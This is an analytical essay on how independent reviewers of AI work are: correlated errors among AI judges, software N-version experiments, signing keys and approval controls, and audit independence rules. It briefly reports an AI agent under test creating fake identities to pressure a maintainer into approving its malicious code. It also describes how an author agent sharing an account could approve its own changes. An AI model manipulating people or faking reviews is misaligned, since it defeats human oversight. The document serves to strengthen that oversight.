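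Even with 150 errors, the margin of error is roughly 0.15 either way, and it would be much wider with good reviewers and few faults. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and r is 0.3, a test with 20 planted faults has a 47% chance of finding none that escape both, which would make the reviewers look independent. With 200 faults, we would expect about seven joint misses at r = 0.3 and two under independence, which is usually enough to tell the difference. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study of AI models that judge text, also found that estimates settled at about 200 items, but those judges were wrong on about a third of the items, and reviewers who rarely err need a longer test. For software that must almost never fail, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment could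 justify assuming independence.

Planted faults may also differ from real ones. Song's logs indicate that Claude Opus 4.6 both planted the errors and reviewed the work. Song used a program to match each reviewer's findings to the planted errors but did not check its accuracy by hand, and could not check the records of the same-model reviews against raw output. I would therefore treat 0.31 more as a worked example than as a property of these models. A developer with a record of real faults found after release could test reviewers on those as well.

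### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, every version is run, and the majority answer is used. The usual calculations of its benefit assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

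Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Every program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random cases. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

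When failures are rare, even a modest correlation can greatly increase the number of joint failures. A Virginia program failed 2,297 times and an Irvine program 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice. They failed together 325 times, although the correlation between their failures was only about r = 0.22.

Many of the shared faults came from errors in geometry. For instance, more than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults. The common faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom cannot explain those faults.

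Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students disputed the result, arguing that the programs were small, the testing inadequate and the programming process casual. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

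In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make two programs fail on the same case, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They also cited a NASA-led experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which ran 20 programs on 921,000 cases and again found that the programs did not fail independently. Its programmers followed a process close to the one the critics recommended, and John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team. This is Knight and Leveson's own account of the dispute, but the NASA result is hard to attribute to careless students.

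*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs drew the wrong circle around three points, and the same failures appeared across different agents and languages.

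### Shared errors in language models

Early research on AI reviewers tested whether a model favours its own writing, which Panickssery and colleagues (2024) called self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They counted a model as evaluating itself even if it had different instructions when it wrote the text. This preference can be correct, since a strong model may well have written the best answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate for this reason. Harmful self-preference persisted, particularly on tasks that the evaluating model itself did badly, where review is most needed.

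Using a different model avoids self-preference in the strict sense, but two models can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. This measure differs from r, which reflects how often two models are wrong on the same questions, whatever answers they give. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

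Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more two models' answers agreed than their accuracy would produce by chance. They then had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The experiment does not prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

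Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, AI reviewers will miss fewer faults but share more of their misses. For example, if each reviewer's miss rate falls from 10% to 5% while r rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance that both miss a fault falls only from 3.7% to 3.1%.

Kohli estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number is about n / (1 + (n − 1)r). When nine judges from seven model families classified how pairs of sentences were related, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of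 the time.

Some of those errors may have been differences of opinion, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagree about many of the test sentences. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. The judges included GPT-4o and other models that developers have since replaced. The errors of current models may be correlated to a different degree, but the trend that Goel and colleagues found gives little reason to expect a lower correlation.

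### Choosing a reviewer for an AI model's work

Suppose an AI model has written some code and its developer wants a second opinion. The options differ in how separate the reviewer is from that model and from the company that built it.

| Reviewer | Separation from the authoring model | Separation from its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new prompt in the same conversation | None | None |
| Same model, fresh context | Role, in a weak sense; process in part, since it does not see the author's reasoning | None |
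| Another model from the same developer | Role; process in part | None |
| Another developer's model | Role; process in part | Role; principal only if someone else pays for, instructs and can replace it |
| A human | Role; process if she gathers her own evidence | None for an employee of the product team; up to all four for an outsider |

Credential separation depends on who holds the keys, so none of these choices creates it by itself. The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' AI teams ran on the same model as the rest of its team, so it belongs in the second row at best.

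Changing the prompt does little to make judges less correlated. Rewording the instructions left the correlation between Kohli's judges at 0.39, and asking them to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Staying in the same conversation has a further drawback. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own earlier output more favourably than identical output attributed to another model.

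Reviewing work in a fresh session takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is weak grounds for calling a review independent. It ought to help, because *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, cites a test in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when the errors appeared to come from outside. In Song's later analysis, however, a fresh session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, and the difference could easily be chance.

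Moving to another model from the same developer probably adds a little more independence. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. Chen found a similar gap on one set of questions (0.53 against 0.46) and almost none on a harder set. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies, so checking that two models have different developers is a poor substitute for measuring r.

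Another developer's model can still find errors that a second review by the same model would miss. In Song's experiment, one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, the most of any pairing Song compared. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from using a stronger reviewer than from using a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from a third developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

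Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a clearer advantage for mixing models. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then took majority votes among the programs. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, but less than 30% when the same model had written all three. Replacing a language model with another kind of AI judge may not solve the problem either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two kinds of judge. The paper's possible explanations include similar training and unstated conventions in the marking scheme, which would mislead any reviewer who used it.

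Human reviewers may share fewer errors than AI reviewers. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people was equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. The comparison favours people, because the human majority view defined the right answer. The human estimate also covers only errors that people share with one another, but a developer who adds a human to an AI reviewer needs to know how often both miss the same fault. A human who reads only the AI reviewer's summary will miss any fault the summary leaves out.

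### What a correlated reviewer is worth

A second reviewer who shares some of the first one's errors is still better than none. By the formula, the second reviewer catches a share (1 − p)(1 − r) of the faults that the first misses. If each misses 10% of faults, an independent second reviewer catches 90% of what the first missed, and one with r = 0.3 catches 63%. The correlated reviewer provides 70% of the benefit of an independent one, which may be excellent value if she is cheap.

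In software experiments, majority voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the rate fell from 0.07% for single programs to 0.004% for groups of three. In Ron and colleagues' version, it fell from 387 failures per million cases to 131. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the other two in a group could outvote. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting does not help when most programs in a group make the same mistake.

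A second reviewer's approval should still count for less if the two reviewers' errors are correlated. Suppose one release in five has a serious fault, and each reviewer misses 10% of these faults and approves every sound release. After one approval, the chance of a fault is 2.4%. A second approval lowers it to 0.25% if the reviewers' errors are independent, but only to 0.9% if their correlation, r, is 0.3, and not at all if r is 1. Someone who assumed independence when r was 0.3 would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of nearly four.

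A reported fault needs no such discount, because someone can check the code. Investigating any reviewer's objection is therefore usually better than taking a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 AI models voted on legal questions, and the majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right.

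Some objections will be false alarms, so investigating every one wastes some effort. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer but also rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, while a reviewer from another model family made 2.3. Of the two, only the reviewer from the other family improved accuracy significantly.

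A developer that advertises approval by two AI reviewers should publish how many planted faults each of them missed, how many both missed, and how often they rejected sound work. If it has not measured these figures and both reviewers run on the same model, it would be prudent to count their two approvals as one.

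## Separating the credentials that sign an approval

A reviewer can find every fault in a model and still be unable to stop its release if the developer can approve it in the reviewer's name. Credential separation prevents this by denying the developer access to the means of approval. This is fairly easy to enforce in software, since a release system can refuse any file that lacks the right signature, but it is harder to know what the signature means.

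### What a digital signature proves

Suppose a reviewer wants to approve the file that contains a finished model. She has two mathematically linked keys: a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which sets the US government's rules for such signatures, describes a process that usually goes like this:

1. Her computer runs the file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short string called a digest. Changing the file would almost certainly change the digest.
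2. The computer uses the digest and her private key to calculate the signature.
3. The release system works out the digest of the file it received, then uses her public key to check that the signature matches.

If the check succeeds, somebody used her private key to sign this exact file.

Checking a signature does not prove who held the key. NIST notes that anyone with a valid pair of keys could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. So someone the release system trusts must vouch that the public key belongs to the reviewer, usually by issuing a certificate. If another party generates her keys, it also knows the private one and could sign as her. A developer that issues its reviewer's keys or certificates can approve its own releases without touching the device she carries.

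The check also doesn't prove that she read anything. The security expert Schneier (2000) argued in *Crypto-Gram* that a signature shows only that the private key was in a computer when the computer calculated the signature. A malicious program could show her one document and sign another. Keeping the key in separate hardware would not prevent this, because the hardware signs whatever the computer sends it. Schneier's remedy was a trusted device with its own screen and keyboard. Even that would only partly help if she were approving an AI model, because nobody can read billions of numbers on a screen. She would have to compare the digest shown on the device with the digest of the version she tested.

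Finally, a signature carries no information about whom the signer serves. The developer's employee and an outside evaluator can both produce perfectly valid ones.

SLSA (2026), a project that publishes security requirements for producing software, writes that "a signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one." It describes an attack in May 2026 in which attackers released 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a legitimate software project. The packages carried valid signed statements that correctly named TanStack's code and build process, because the attackers had got their own code into that process and taken the credential it used to sign. SLSA's Build Level 3 requires the signing credential to be out of reach of the process that builds the software, and TanStack's build system did not meet that level. An AI developer would have the same weakness if the product team's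 code ran on the machine that held the reviewer's key.

### Controls on who can approve

Software teams have several ways to stop one person from approving a change alone. Most of these apply to a protected branch, the official line of versions that a team releases from.

| Control | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | A second person must agree to each change | The two collude, or the second approves without looking |
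| Protected branch | The system refuses changes that have not met the rules | An administrator switches the rules off, makes a change and switches them back on |
| Separate accounts for author and reviewer | The system can stop an account from approving its own change | One person controls both accounts |
| Hardware-held key | The private key stays inside a device, which makes it hard to copy | The computer sends the device the wrong file to sign |
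| Threshold signing | Approval needs signatures from k of n keys | One party controls k keys |
| Tamper-evident log | Each entry includes a digest of the one before, so altering an old entry changes all the later ones | Nobody reads the log, or nobody outside has a copy to compare it with |

Two-person approval is segregation of duties applied to a single change. The current SLSA specification, version 1.2, released in November 2025, added four levels of requirements for writing and reviewing code (SLSA, 2025). Only the highest level requires two-party review.

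At Level 4, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted persons to agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. A trusted person is a human the organisation has authorised. The two can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers if the author is not trusted. Their approval covers only the final version, so any later edit needs another review. It also covers only one context, so code approved for one project needs a new review before it enters another. The system must show reviewers clearly what the change would do.

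The specification lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates other software automatically, from two-person review. This is hard to reconcile with SLSA's list of threats, which includes an attacker taking over such a program and recommends two-person review of its changes. The list also describes an attacker who exploits an organisation's exemption for documentation by disguising a malicious program as a help file. An organisation that wants to rely on Level 4 should probably grant very few exemptions, and none for anything that a computer might run.

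Another threat on the list is a person who proposes a change from one account and approves it from another. An early version of SLSA made the software's producer responsible for matching accounts to people. Somebody has to do this by hand, because nobody can tell from two signatures whether one person holds both keys.

SLSA acknowledges that it does not address collusion, cleverly disguised faults or reviewers who approve without looking. It also cannot protect users from a developer that sets out to harm them, which is the most important gap for independence. Level 4 protects a developer from a rogue employee, but two employees of that developer can satisfy it without any outside approval.

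### Counting principals instead of keys

The best test of a signing arrangement is to count the distinct principals whose consent it needs, rather than the keys. An assessor can list the keys and write beside each one everyone who can use it, including administrators and anyone with permission to sign for the holder. If several holders answer to the same party, their keys all count as that party's. This may apply to holders whom the party appoints and can replace.

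Suppose that releasing a model takes three of five keys. The developer holds three, a testing laboratory holds one and a university holds one. The developer can approve a release alone. The laboratory and the university have only two keys between them, so they can neither approve a release nor block one. The developer could truthfully announce that approval takes three signatures and that three organisations hold keys, even though the developer is the only principal whose consent is needed.

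For larger schemes, put the principals in order of how many keys they hold, m₁ being the largest number. The fewest principals that can approve is the smallest t for which:

> m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ ≥ k

A principal with m of the n keys can block a release by itself if the other keys are too few to reach the threshold, which is when n − m < k. The table applies both formulas to the example and some alternatives.

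| Rule | Who holds the keys | Fewest principals that can approve | Can the laboratory block a release alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 | Developer 3, laboratory 1, university 1 | 1 | No |
| Any 4 of 5 | The same | 2 | No |
| All 5 | The same | 3 | Yes |
| Any 3 of 5 | Five organisations, 1 each | 3 | No |
| The laboratory's key and any 2 others | Developer 3, laboratory 1, university 1 | 2 | Yes |

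Raising the threshold to four means the developer needs somebody else's consent, but the developer can go to the university if the laboratory refuses. Spreading the keys among five organisations does not give the laboratory a veto either. If the laboratory is the reviewer, the rule has to require its key specifically, as in the last row. Requiring all five keys also gives the laboratory a veto, but then a single lost key or absent signatory stops every release.

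### Ronin's five of nine keys

Ronin is a network that handles cryptocurrency for players of the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022 it had nine validators, computers that each held a signing key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. That March, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar (Fortune, 2022).

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains how the attackers got the signatures. The game's maker, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the validators, and an organisation called the Axie DAO ran another. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with the number of users, the Axie DAO allowed the company to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so attackers who broke into Sky Mavis's systems could obtain all five signatures.

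Withdrawals formally required at least two organisations to agree, but control of one company's systems was enough to approve them. A list of official key holders would not have shown this, so anyone counting principals should ask who can obtain each signature and repeat the count when arrangements change.

Ronin had chosen a threshold of five because some validators were not keeping up with the network. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight, leaving Sky Mavis's four keys well short. Ronin also blamed the theft on having too few validators, and planned to increase them from nine to 21 within three months and eventually to more than 100, according to its *Back to Building*. The higher threshold was a clear improvement, but the extra validators would help much less if Sky Mavis or its close partners ran them.

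The theft also shows that logging an action does not ensure that anyone notices it. The withdrawals were recorded from the start on the blockchain, which is a tamper-evident log. But Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large outflows, and it noticed the withdrawals six days later, after a user was unable to withdraw money.

### XZ Utils and the accounts that wanted a new maintainer

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools included in many Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, a contributor called Jia Tan began sending harmless changes in late 2021. In spring 2022, two other accounts complained about slow progress, then urged Collin, who had mentioned long-term mental health problems, to hand the project over to someone else.

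The Intercept (2024) reported that by the end of the year Jia Tan could add code directly and, as co-maintainer, did not need anyone's approval. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on other people's machines. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it about a month later, when the affected versions were mostly in test releases of Linux.

Cox thinks the complaining accounts were probably fakes created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control, because many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else online. The evidence is circumstantial, but another account with no other online presence later pressed Debian, a major version of Linux, to adopt a compromised release. If Cox is right, Collin thought he was hearing from several frustrated users but was dealing with one party. None of these accounts had a vote or a key, so the principals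 behind requests and endorsements are worth counting as well as those behind signatures.

A rule requiring two-party review might have helped, because Collin would have had to approve Jia Tan's changes. It would not have been a complete defence, because some of the malicious code was in test files that reviewers rarely read closely, and some was in the release package but not in the code a reviewer would have checked. A project with one overworked volunteer may also have nobody to be the second reviewer, and a patient attacker could seek that role too.

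AI could make this kind of pressure much easier to apply. In July 2026, according to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent under test created fake identities to press a human maintainer to approve its malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### AI agents that share an account

Suppose a developer has one AI agent write code and another review it, and both use the same service account, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. The log shows that this account both proposed and approved a change. It would look the same whether the second agent studied the change carefully or never ran and the first agent sent the approval itself, so it doesn't prove that a review took place. *The Unverified Developer* (2026), a talk at an event hosted by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, warned that existing security models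 break down when one entity both generates and reviews code.

Giving the agents separate accounts would not meet SLSA's Level 4, because its trusted persons are human. The developer could exempt the agents as trusted robots, but under SLSA nobody should be able to influence such a robot's identity or code unilaterally. That condition is hard to meet for an agent that follows written instructions, because anyone who can edit the instructions can change what it approves.

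A minimal arrangement that would provide evidence of a review has five parts:

1. The agents have separate accounts. The author can propose changes but not approve them, and the reviewer can approve changes but not edit them.
2. The reviewer runs on a machine that the author cannot reach, and its signing key stays there.
3. The reviewer signs its verdict together with the digest of the final version. The protected branch accepts only a version with that digest.
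4. A log that neither agent can alter keeps what the reviewer received, what it reported, and which model and instructions it used.
5. Changing the branch rules, the accounts or the reviewer's instructions takes two people, at least one of them from outside the product team.

The first three parts show that the reviewer's account approved this version and that the author agent could not have done so itself. The log is the evidence that a review happened, because anyone with access can read the findings and compare them with the code. The fifth part prevents a member of the product team from quietly replacing the reviewer with a program that approves everything. The developer can test the quality of the review separately with planted faults.

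Even with all five parts, there is only one principal, because the developer runs both agents. There would be two only if an outside organisation ran the reviewer and held its key, or co-signed each approval. That would be excessive for most code changes, but not for publishing a frontier model's weights.

### A named signatory or a shared account

In many countries, the accountant who leads an audit signs the report in her own name as well as her firm's, so people know whom to question if the report turns out to be wrong. After Wirecard collapsed, Germany's audit regulator fined five auditors and their firm.

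When ten engineers share an account, an approval from it does not show which of them gave it. An investigator would have to find out, and each engineer could plausibly point to the other nine. A former employee who remembers the password might still be able to approve releases. The company cannot shut out one person without changing the password for everybody, which gives it a reason to delay.

An audit report also describes what the auditor examined and concluded, while an approval in a release system may be a single click. Schneier argues that a handwritten signature gives a judge some reason to believe that the signer held the document and agreed to it, which a digital signature does not. A reviewer can provide part of that evidence by signing a short statement with a key that only she can use. The statement might say that she tested the version with a given digest for two weeks in March,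 and that the developer did not show her the training data. She could still be careless or lying, as an auditor could, but she would have made a specific claim that others can check.

Naming individuals has drawbacks. A reviewer who blocks a popular product may face harassment, and a developer may find it easier to pressure one person than an institution. An evaluator could reduce these risks by publishing only its own name and keeping a record of the responsible person for a regulator or court. The public would then have to trust that somebody will ask for the record when it matters.

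Nobody can fine an AI reviewer or take away its licence, so a person has to answer for its approvals. An engineer who had to sign 300 of them a day would be vouching for work she had no time to check. It would be more honest for each approval to state that she is responsible only for how she set up and tested the reviewer and for the sample of its reviews that she read herself.

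## Separating who appoints and pays the reviewer

A reviewer with her own evidence and her own signing key can still lose her job for using them. Principal separation protects her by barring the developer from appointing, paying, instructing or dismissing her. Anyone who holds one of these four powers can influence a review, and different parties can hold different powers.

| Power | What to check | How a developer could misuse it |
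|---|---|---|
| Appoint | Who chooses the reviewer, and from what list? | It picks the candidate with a name for leniency |
| Pay | Who sets the fee, and can anyone withhold it? | It offers more work after a mild report |
| Instruct | Who writes the terms of the review, and who can change them? | It narrows the question when a fault comes into view |
| Dismiss | Who can end the contract or let it lapse, and on what grounds? | It replaces a critic without giving a reason |

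A developer can pay for a review without gaining much influence over it. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person". The firm always pays, according to Kalkar and colleagues, but the regulator can choose the reviewer itself. Paying gives the firm little influence if it owes the fee whatever the report says. The firm has more influence when it appoints the reviewer, because a reviewer who wants future appointments has a reason to be easy to work with.

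A developer can remove a reviewer without firing them by letting their contract lapse, so a single five-year term protects a reviewer better than a one-year contract that the developer may renew. It also matters who chooses the people who appoint the reviewer, because the members of a board committee that hires the reviewer may owe their own seats to the chief executive.

Financial audit is the best case to study because legislators have moved the powers to appoint and pay auditors from one party to another, and researchers have tried to measure the results.

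### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron, then the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms at the time. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, including about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting.

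Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, which called the combination "an integrated audit". Andersen helped design Enron's most complex transactions from the start, which the chairman of the board's audit committee considered a great benefit. Andersen therefore lacked role separation as well. It billed about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors, entities meant to protect Enron against losses on its investments. In 2001, Andersen decided that the accounting method it had advocated for the Raptors broke accounting rules. The correction reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

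Enron's managers could also get rid of an individual reviewer without dismissing the firm. In March 2001, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request. The directors the subcommittee interviewed said they had known nothing about it. A contract that protects only the firm from dismissal would not have kept Bass in that role.

The audit committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year, but it relied mostly on Andersen's own statements. At a hearing, Senator Susan Collins asked the committee's chairman whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He said no, and that auditors "would not last very long if they did that."

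Some of the directors had their own ties to Enron. Lord Wakeham, a member of the audit committee, had worried that Andersen might be too close to the company's managers. But Enron was paying him a consulting retainer of $6,000 a month on top of his director's fees, and he could have lost that income if he had pressed his concern.

None of this proves that Andersen approved bad accounts to keep its fees. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), a special committee of Enron's board found that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities", but that finding concerns its work, not its motives. The consulting fees attracted most of the criticism, but even without any consulting work, Andersen would still have had $25 million in audit fees to lose.

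### The rules after Enron

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act makes the audit committee of a listed company's board responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. Committee members may not accept consulting fees from the company, which would have ruled out Lord Wakeham. Managers may not coerce or mislead the auditor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires a company that changes its auditor to announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the departing auditor. That auditor must then say whether it agrees with the company's account, which makes it hard for a company to dismiss a critical auditor without investors finding out.

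The Act also bans auditors from keeping an audit client's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audit, or acting as its manager, broker or lawyer, among other things. They may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

The SEC's Rule 2-01 adds a general test, which an auditor fails if it is not "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment", or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it is not. The rule therefore covers independence both in fact and in appearance. In applying the test, the SEC considers whether a relationship gives the auditor an interest that conflicts with the audit, leads it to audit its own work, makes it act as the client's manager or employee, or makes it the client's advocate.

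Many other countries base their rules on the IESBA code, the international code of ethics for accountants, which differs from the US rules on several points.

| Subject | US rules | IESBA code |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view counts | A reasonable investor's | A reasonable and informed third party's |
| Other services | A list of banned services | For listed companies and other clients of public interest, no service that might lead the firm to audit its own work |
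| Rotation of the lead partner | After five years, for at least five years | After seven years, for at least five years |
| Dependence on one client's fees | No percentage limit in Rule 2-01 | Limits of 15% and 30%, depending on the client |

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it is funded by compulsory fees on listed companies and broker-dealers, and it can take legal action against those that don't pay. The SEC oversees its budget and appoints its members to staggered terms. The current members' terms end between October 2026 and October 2030, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Public Policy and Technical Alert February 2026* (2026). Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, the SEC has been able to remove members without giving a reason. These arrangements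 separate the PCAOB well from the firms it inspects but hardly at all from the SEC.

An auditor under these rules has much more principal separation from the client's managers than Andersen had, but almost none from the client itself. The company still pays the auditor, and its directors still choose the firm. Directors are less likely than managers to have something to hide, but if they own shares, they also lose money when an auditor refuses to sign off on the accounts.

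### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The SEC last made notable changes to Rule 2-01 in October 2020. SEC staff had proposed concentrating on relationships and services "more likely to pose threats" to an auditor's objectivity. For example, a student loan that an auditor took out from a client before working on its audit no longer breaks the rule. In the SEC's *Promoting an Effective Auditor Independence Framework*, its chairman said the changes modernised a few discrete points and that the rules should stay restrictive, because even the appearance of improper influence can undermine confidence.

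The SEC is now reviewing the rules again. Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, reports that the chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denied at a conference in June that the SEC wants to weaken them, saying "nothing could be further from the truth." In December 2025 he had said there were no immediate plans for new rules. His office is updating its published guidance and studying private equity investment in accounting firms, which gives auditors new owners with interests of their own, and the adoption of AI by auditors and their clients. Hohl also mentioned a complaint from one company's directors that independence restrictions left them no choice of auditor. Large multinationals need an auditor with offices all over the world, and few firms have them.

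The PCAOB may lose its own independence rules, which it adopted temporarily more than twenty years ago. Hohl said in May, "They don't need their own rules," according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). Federal securities law gives him a legal basis by letting the SEC set independence standards itself, as his office pointed out in a statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025). Removing duplicate rules would do little harm if the SEC's are at least as strict.

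Larger listed companies must currently have an outside auditor test their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep their accounts accurate. An SEC proposal from May 2026 would leave most listed companies exempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that the threshold for the largest category of company would rise from $700 million to $2 billion. Managers would still have to report on the controls, so investors in exempt companies would have a first-party assessment instead of an outside one.

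In 2024 the PCAOB adopted QC 1000, a standard for how audit firms check the quality of their work. It would have required firms with more than 100 listed clients to appoint at least one outsider to evaluate the firm's conclusions about its own quality controls. In September 2026, the PCAOB announced that it was dropping this requirement before it took effect (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the change in early November, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026), and the rest of the standard applies from December 15.

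The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said that the firm would choose, pay, evaluate and possibly remove the outsider, who might therefore prefer keeping the job to challenging the firm (Ho, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*). A critic of the whole audit industry could have made the same argument. A real safeguard would need independent control over all of these decisions, which he thought would be hard to arrange for private firms.

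Logothetis was right about the weakness, but a dependent outsider may still be better than none. Representatives of investors had asked the PCAOB to keep some form of independent challenge. PCAOB member George Botic regretted that the board had not kept the requirement for just the five firms with more than 500 listed clients, which could easily afford it. The PCAOB could also have appointed the outsiders itself. The loss may be small in practice, since PCAOB inspectors already examine these firms. But by Logothetis's reasoning, a company's audit committee should not choose the company's auditor either, and the PCAOB has not proposed to change that.

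Investors may also have less of a voice inside the PCAOB. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks.

### When one client provides too much of the income

If the developer has to pay, a reviewer can at least avoid relying on any one developer for too much of its income. The IESBA code limits how far an audit firm can depend on one client's fees. When a listed company or other public interest entity provides more than 15% of a firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before it signs. If the share stays above 15% for five years, the firm must resign unless there is a compelling public interest reason to continue. For other clients, the firm must consider an outside review once the share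 has been above 30% for five years.

Suppose an AI evaluator has an income of $20 million, of which $4 million comes from one developer. It depends on that developer for 20% of its income. Now suppose that the developer also gives it computing time worth $2 million. This adds to both the developer's contribution and the total:

> ($4 million + $2 million) / ($20 million + $2 million) = 27%

Both figures are over the 15% limit. With about $2.9 million of free computing, the share would also pass 30%. An evaluator that counted only its cash income would report 20% in every case.

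Whether to count the free computing is debatable. If the evaluator can use it only to test that developer's model, it would not need the computing after losing the developer as a client, so 27% overstates its dependence. If the evaluator can use the computing for anything, the gift is equivalent to money. An evaluator could publish the figures with and without the computing and explain the terms of the gift.

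The share of income can also understate the pressure. Suppose the same evaluator has annual costs of $18.5 million and could cut only $1 million of them if the developer left. Its $1.5 million surplus would become a $1.5 million loss. A developer that pays nothing yet but might sign a large contract next year would not appear in the calculation.

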